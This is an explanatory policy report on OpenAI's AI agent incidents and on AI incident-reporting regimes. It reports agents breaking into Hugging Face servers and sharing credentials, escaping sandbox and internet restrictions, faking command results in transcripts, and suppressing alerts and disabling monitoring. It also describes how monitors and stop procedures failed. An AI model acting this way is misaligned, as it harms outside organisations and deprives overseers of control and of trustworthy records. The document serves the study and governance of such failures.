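4. Incident response. OpenAI is defining which alerts staff must escalate, who has to respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart.

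The first two parts would limit the damage from another attempt, while the third is meant to make attempts less likely. OpenAI supports the plan with two results from its own retrospective tests.

OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. However, a correct alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, did not stop the tests, so the extra warning would have helped only if staff had acted on it. OpenAI had also used what it learned from the incident to improve how its monitors detect this kind of behaviour, which made detecting the same incident an easier test.

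OpenAI also found that adding the standing instructions and surrounding software of its public products could reduce agents' tendency to compromise systems during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. It calls the experiments preliminary and gives neither the underlying rates nor the number of runs. A large reduction is plausible, since an explicit prohibition also stopped Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's replays. But about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and a hundredfold reduction in that number would still leave seven. A single agent found the first set of Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the rest.

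### What the independent review covered

OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate while its own inquiry was still running. The investigators were Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI in July and August and took no payment, though they accepted about $400,000 in credit for using OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions.

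They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and that some had refused to join the attack. About 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined contained faked command results. All the fakes they noticed were small tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. The two findings may concern different runs or logs. The difference needs explaining because a monitor that reads false records can't be relied on.

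There was too much evidence for three people to read. According to Redwood Research, the researchers delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The researchers did not catch the model lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

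The terms also excluded how training had produced the behaviour, how well the safeguards worked and whether OpenAI's planned repairs were adequate. The review therefore does not independently confirm OpenAI's findings about training or its two retrospective claims. METR told The Decoder that a full investigation could take weeks or months and would assess whether the planned repairs address the root causes.

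Others asked for more evidence. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI to release details for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Forlini noted that OpenAI's report left out the prompt the company had given the agents and was less technical than Hugging Face's own account. The independent review summarises the prompt but does not give outsiders the records needed to repeat the analysis.

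### A run that did not stop

On 20 September, a real incident tested parts of the new plan. An agent in a training run had to identify a person from clues in a blog post. Its search tool returned irrelevant results, so it looked for another way to find the answer and got around the restrictions on its internet access. It then sent questions to an outside chatbot.

Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the run should have stopped automatically but did not, and that staff were then unsure whether it should have done so. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, although the limit for severe alerts was half an hour.

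The cause was also familiar. A tool had failed, and the agent kept looking for a workaround. OpenAI says the reward already penalised this behaviour correctly, so the penalty was not enough to prevent it. The company abandoned training that model and paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and searched for further weaknesses.

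The training pause was OpenAI's second in three months. It began hours after the company disclosed that agents searching US government websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. In one case, agents copied public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that the incidents did not appear to expose non-public information, and that OpenAI expects to pause again as new problems emerge.

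### Where each case broke down

In the case of the long-running model, the limits failed first. The model had two conflicting instructions about where to post, and its sandbox did not enforce the right one. OpenAI detected the problem and intervened. Testing was the weakest later step, because OpenAI published too little to show how well the repair worked.

The Hugging Face case also began with poor limits, including impossible tasks and a sandbox with hidden ways out. But OpenAI had at least three chances to recover. In May a team detected the behaviour, but nobody with the authority to stop the training intervened. In June the alert reached people who could have recommended a stop, but they did not. In July staff intervened, but their diagnosis was too narrow, and they restored the evaluations without testing whether agents could escape again.

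Intervention failed in the September run. Someone had acknowledged the alert, but the automatic stop did not work and staff hesitated, so better detection would not have fixed the problem. Stopping agents faster would not be enough on its own, since agents went from one compromised Hugging Face server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours, and had stolen working credentials well before that. OpenAI also has to prevent training from rewarding such behaviour.

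Detection may be weaker than the August plan assumed. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Monitoring needs to run where the monitored agent can't change it.

### California's lawsuit

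On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and for unfair business practices, including misleading statements about safety. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The warnings from May to July partly support that view. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while its summary of the report says they "should have".

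The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that these are cases the company reported, not confirmed attacks. OpenAI had disclosed only 27 of them publicly, according to a summary of the complaint in An ninh Thủ đô's Vietnamese news report *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng*. Some of the others may have been trivial, but outsiders can't tell without a description of each.

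OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. No court has ruled on the claims. The state wants a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, a small sum for OpenAI. More importantly, the state also wants a court order requiring secure testing and monitoring, and wants the defendants to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

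### The outside assessors

On the same day, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations to examine its models and safeguards. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their assignments:

- Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.
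- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and publish what it finds.

Apollo plans a much larger effort than the August review, with six people working within OpenAI for four months. If all six work full time, that is about 500 working days in total, compared with 18 for the three researchers in the summer. Apollo will also examine whether training encouraged models to undermine their developers, which the earlier review could not address.

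The access is still narrower than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. Those messages might have shown what staff knew in May. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

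OpenAI also controls part of the evidence. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on technical, security or intellectual-property grounds and choose which staff Apollo may speak to. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes some protections for Apollo. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how redactions limit its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

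These terms should show readers many of the gaps in the evidence. But as ITPro describes them, none of the four assignments includes measuring how quickly OpenAI's staff stop a run after a correct alert.

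## What must be reported outside the organisation, and how do others learn from it?

OpenAI's outside assessors will study one company, but other developers may repeat its mistakes if they don't learn what went wrong there. Airlines once had the same problem. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board, because its crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

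### Confidential reporting in aviation

The US aviation regulator, the FAA, responded with a scheme for reporting near misses. Because the FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences, pilots had a good reason not to report near misses to it. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no such power, to collect the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976 and accepts reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and dispatchers.

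People who report aviation safety problems to NASA get two kinds of protection. NASA removes names and other identifying details before a report enters its database, and FAA rules forbid using the reports to punish anyone, except when they involve accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it still won't penalise someone who reported it to NASA within ten days, as long as the violation was inadvertent, involved no accident or crime, and was the person's first in five years.

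NASA's analysts, who include experienced pilots and controllers, read the reports and may phone the reporter for details before removing identifying information. They send alerts about hazards to the FAA and others who can correct them, and publish lessons in a newsletter. A crew that narrowly missed a mountain today could therefore warn pilots at other airlines without admitting the mistake to its employer.

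It is hard to tell how many accidents this has prevented. Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, credit the FAA's and NASA's databases with a pivotal role in improving safety standards, but better aircraft and training also made flying safer. The number of reports doesn't show how many accidents were prevented, because reporting is voluntary and the share of errors reported can change. If pilots reported 10 per cent of runway errors one year and 20 per cent the next, reports could rise from 200 to 300 while errors fell from 2,000 to 1,500.

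*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted system for collecting reports of near misses in AI. It also cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. A scheme that relied only on monitors would have missed many of these incidents or detected them later.

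### Databases built from news reports

The AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone, and its editors decide which to include. Russo and colleagues used a version with 3,805 reports of 815 incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that searches reputable news media for harm involving AI. The AI Incident Database includes events that nearly caused harm, while the OECD counts an event as an incident only if harm occurred and uses the term "hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to harm.

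These databases show that a kind of failure has happened, which is useful to a developer who thought it impossible, but they rarely record why. One entry in the AI Incident Database describes how a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent and sent 24 Amazon workers to hospital. Readers can't tell from the entry's summary whether the robot failed to detect the can, gripped it too hard or ran over it, so managers of another warehouse wouldn't know whether to change their sensors, their grippers or the way they store cans.

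News coverage also doesn't show reliably how common each failure is. A journalist is more likely to hear about an accident that puts 24 people in hospital than about a robot that keeps stopping just in time. The database has an average of 4.7 reports per incident, so editors have to identify reports of the same event. Russo and colleagues trained language models to suggest matches, and found that using the whole report instead of only its title improved the rankings by 15 to 25 percentage points. This would save editors time, but it wouldn't help them find out what caused an incident.

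Analysts also need to find incidents with similar causes. The AI Incident Database has several classification schemes, some based on the cause of a failure and others on the harm. Sidhu and colleagues report that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. A factory manager therefore could not find out how often operators had ignored a correct alarm after many false ones just by counting entries.

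*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a workshop presentation published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing. Reporting is a formal notice to an authority, while information sharing is a continuing exchange between developers, researchers, governments and the public. A report helps other developers only if someone works out the lesson and passes it on.

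### What the law requires

Several laws now require formal reports, or soon will:

| Rule | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | Where the report goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | National authorities |
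| EU code of practice | Signatories with the most capable general-purpose models | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 5 days for a cybersecurity breach, 15 for most other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and national authorities |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
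| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | California's definition | 72 hours | The state's Department of Financial Services |

The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for some high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and for others to 2 August 2028. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so it will presumably have little effect before those dates. Once it applies, the provider must also investigate the incident and take corrective action.

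The code of practice already applies to general-purpose models. Signing it is voluntary, but the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that OpenAI has signed the code, whose safety chapter took effect in August 2025. The code's reporting deadlines run from when a company becomes aware of an incident, so they don't speed up detection. For Anthropic's January 2026 incident, the reporting period would have started about seven months after the incident occurred.

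California's law took effect in January 2026. Law firms describe its scope differently. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) writes that large frontier developers must report, while ZwillGen applies the duty to all frontier developers, as do Sidhu and colleagues. The law covers:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage;
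- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's deception of its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to elicit it.

Only deception is reportable before anyone is harmed, and the conditions for reporting it leave the developer a lot of room for judgement. According to the text of the law on CounselStack, the report need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the model was in internal use. It does not have to explain the cause or the repair.

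Members of the public can report incidents too, according to Sidley's summary of the bill. The state's public-records law doesn't apply to the reports, but California can share them with the federal government, its own legislature and other agencies. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. The summary may show how many serious incidents occurred, but other developers would need more detail to avoid repeating them.

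The attack on Hugging Face shows how high the threshold is. California officials said it did not have to be reported, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara. Nobody died or was injured, so only the condition on deception could plausibly have applied. OpenAI did notify EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

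New York has a much shorter deadline than California but uses the same definition, so an event like this would presumably fall below its threshold as well. The earlier warnings inside OpenAI would too, since they caused even less harm.

### Federal guidance for agents

US guidance published on 16 October 2026 covers a much wider range of events. NIST wrote it with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Its title refers to "super intelligence" because a recent executive order directs federal agencies to use that term for AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

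The National Law Review gives the guidance's two main definitions. A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures that limit the task or keep people in charge. A near miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. Neither definition requires anyone to be harmed. The May 2026 event in which OpenAI's agents left each other messages and reached the internet would probably have counted as a control incident.

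An action is "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. Suppose the software agent sends a supplier its competitors' prices. If the agent misunderstood the spreadsheet, this may be a control incident. If it followed instructions that an attacker had hidden in an order form, the action counts as instructed under the guidance, and the company would handle the leak as an ordinary security incident. This distinction helps investigators separate an agent's own failures from attacks, but they may not know which occurred until they have read the agent's records.

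The guidance sets out ten practices in five stages:

1. Prepare. Operators limit each agent's access, build ways to stop it quickly and assume it will find mistakes in its sandbox. Leaders approve the level of risk before a run starts.
2. Detect. Operators monitor the model, the software around it, the computer and the network, and keep the logs where agents can't change them. They also place decoys that raise an alarm if an agent goes outside its permitted area.
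3. Respond. Operators stop the affected run, pause similar agents and preserve evidence, including actions that the controls blocked. People verify the key facts, and models from a different family check the analysis.
4. Recover. Operators rebuild the system from verified copies, test its controls and replay the incident to see whether the stronger controls would catch it. If the incident happened during training, they also make sure that the recovery doesn't reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect.
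5. Report. Operators notify affected organisations and meet their legal duties. They can then share incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA, and publish details where appropriate.

Some of these practices address known faults in the Hugging Face case, such as restarting evaluations without an escape test and using one of the models involved to analyse the attack.

The NIST guidance mainly addresses organisations that train and evaluate agents. An executive at the security company Mitiga objects that this leaves out the organisations agents have broken into (TechRadar, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*). He writes that four AI laboratories disclosed roughly 30 cases between July and October, and that about half of them reached an outside party. He also writes that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one breach. If the affected agency had kept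 its logs for the usual 90 days, it would have had six days to save the earliest evidence.

The practices are voluntary, but according to The National Law Review, courts and others are likely to use them when judging whether a company acted reasonably. The definitions may also appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its general incident-response guide and may add a part on harm from misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions.

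### OpenAI's voluntary deadlines

A month before the federal guidance appeared, OpenAI set itself deadlines for telling the public about such cases. Its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, also included reports on six cases. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company admitting that it had previously disclosed cases ad hoc and often waited until it could combine several in one report.

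Any employee can now flag a case for OpenAI's safety and alignment teams. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes three tracks for publishing cases. OpenAI aims to publish a case within 6 business days if it needs little further work, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, especially those involving other organisations, go on a slower track. This track has no fixed timetable, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Employees who think OpenAI should disclose a case can appeal to senior leaders if their colleagues overrule them.

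These deadlines would be an improvement, since the public waited about 11 months to learn of the oldest of the six cases, which dated from October 2025. But OpenAI says the Hugging Face attack would have gone on the slower track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), so the fixed deadlines exclude the kind of case in which outsiders most need information. OpenAI can publish an initial notice while it investigates, and doing so routinely would help.

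The framework can also cover events that the law leaves out. In one of the six cases, a model looked for exposed access keys on a public site to find a company's earnings, failed, and invented the figures. In another, agents uploaded a workbook to public file-sharing services despite instructions to use only local files. Neither case clearly meets California's definition. Similarly, The Next Web says that posts OpenAI's agents left on a disused wiki do not fit neatly into any of the EU code's categories.

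OpenAI cautions that the reports don't show how often its models misbehave. It could provide a rate by publishing how many runs it searched and how many cases it found, including those it decided not to describe.

### Should the duties be wider?

GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to failures in training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of the most serious events, rules on which records to keep, and checks that companies make repairs and share the lessons. Finally, it calls for better ways to trace an agent to its operator. Hugging Face, for example, disclosed its break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible.

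Rules on records would have to cover suppliers as well as developers. According to ExecutiveGov, participants in a NIST workshop said cloud companies and model providers may hold evidence a customer needs. They recommended contracts that require suppliers to report incidents to customers and preserve evidence. Without such a contract, the company whose agent leaked the prices might be unable to obtain the reasoning the model produced before it sent the file.

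Wider duties would cost more, and a badly drafted one could overwhelm regulators with useless reports. For instance, a rule covering every run with signs of internet access would have included millions of Anthropic's transcripts but only four known serious incidents. A workable rule would have to require a report only when there was evidence of a control failure as well as access. There is a precedent in medical devices, where US rules require manufacturers to report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, even if nobody was hurt.

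Companies also have reason to fear that a candid report will be used against them. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, for example, cites cases that the company itself reported. The National Law Review advises companies to consider having a lawyer direct investigations so that legal privilege can protect the findings, but this would also make the findings harder to share. GovAI proposes testing safe harbours, which would legally protect developers that report early and candidly. Aviation's safe harbour covers inadvertent violations but not accidents or crimes. A similar rule for AI could protect developers that report a near miss while leaving them liable for harm they cause.

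Another option is to separate investigation from punishment, as the FAA did when it turned to NASA. A bill introduced by Senator Edward Markey in September would create a five-member board that could investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging AI risks but could not regulate. Another Senate bill would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, are among those who oppose any new AI safety laws, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

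Short deadlines can also produce wrong explanations. Anthropic took until September to correct its first explanation of the incidents it found in July, so a full analysis due within 15 days would have led other developers to fix their network settings and overlook the models' recklessness. Early notice doesn't have to include the cause. A developer could report what happened within days, explain the cause after testing its explanation, and correct the report if it turns out to be wrong.

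### Approving changes in advance

Even when a developer quickly learns what needs fixing, regulation can delay the fix. In the United States, a manufacturer must normally file a new submission with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. This requirement suits a device that rarely changes, but a developer may want to retrain a model several times a year.

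In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission. The FDA's guidance for AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three parts:

- a description of the planned changes;
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and releasing the update, with criteria that the new version must meet;
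- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of the changes together.

For example, the manufacturer of a program that finds fractures in X-rays could get advance approval to retrain it on images from new scanners. The protocol might require a separate set of test images from each scanner and a minimum share of fractures detected. If the new version missed that target, the manufacturer could not release it under the plan. A version that also looked for tumours would have a new purpose and need its own submission.

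When a manufacturer makes many updates, it matters which version each update is compared with. Suppose the original program detects 95 per cent of fractures, and the protocol allows each update to be one percentage point worse than the version before it. After ten updates, the program could detect as few as 85 per cent without failing a test. If the protocol instead compares every update with the original, the rate can't fall below 94 per cent, apart from measurement error.

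A plan covers only changes that the manufacturer predicted. It would help the manufacturer fix a known weakness faster, such as poor results with unfamiliar scanners, but an adverse event often reveals a fault that nobody expected. If the program missed fractures because of how hospital staff used it, retraining under the plan might not help, and a redesigned screen could need a new submission.

There is little public evidence on how well the plans work in practice. The FDA's records can show that a device has a plan, but they do not show how often manufacturers update their models or whether patients benefit, because an update under the plan needs no submission. Manufacturers could publish the test results for each version, including versions that failed, so that hospitals could check for regressions before installing an update.
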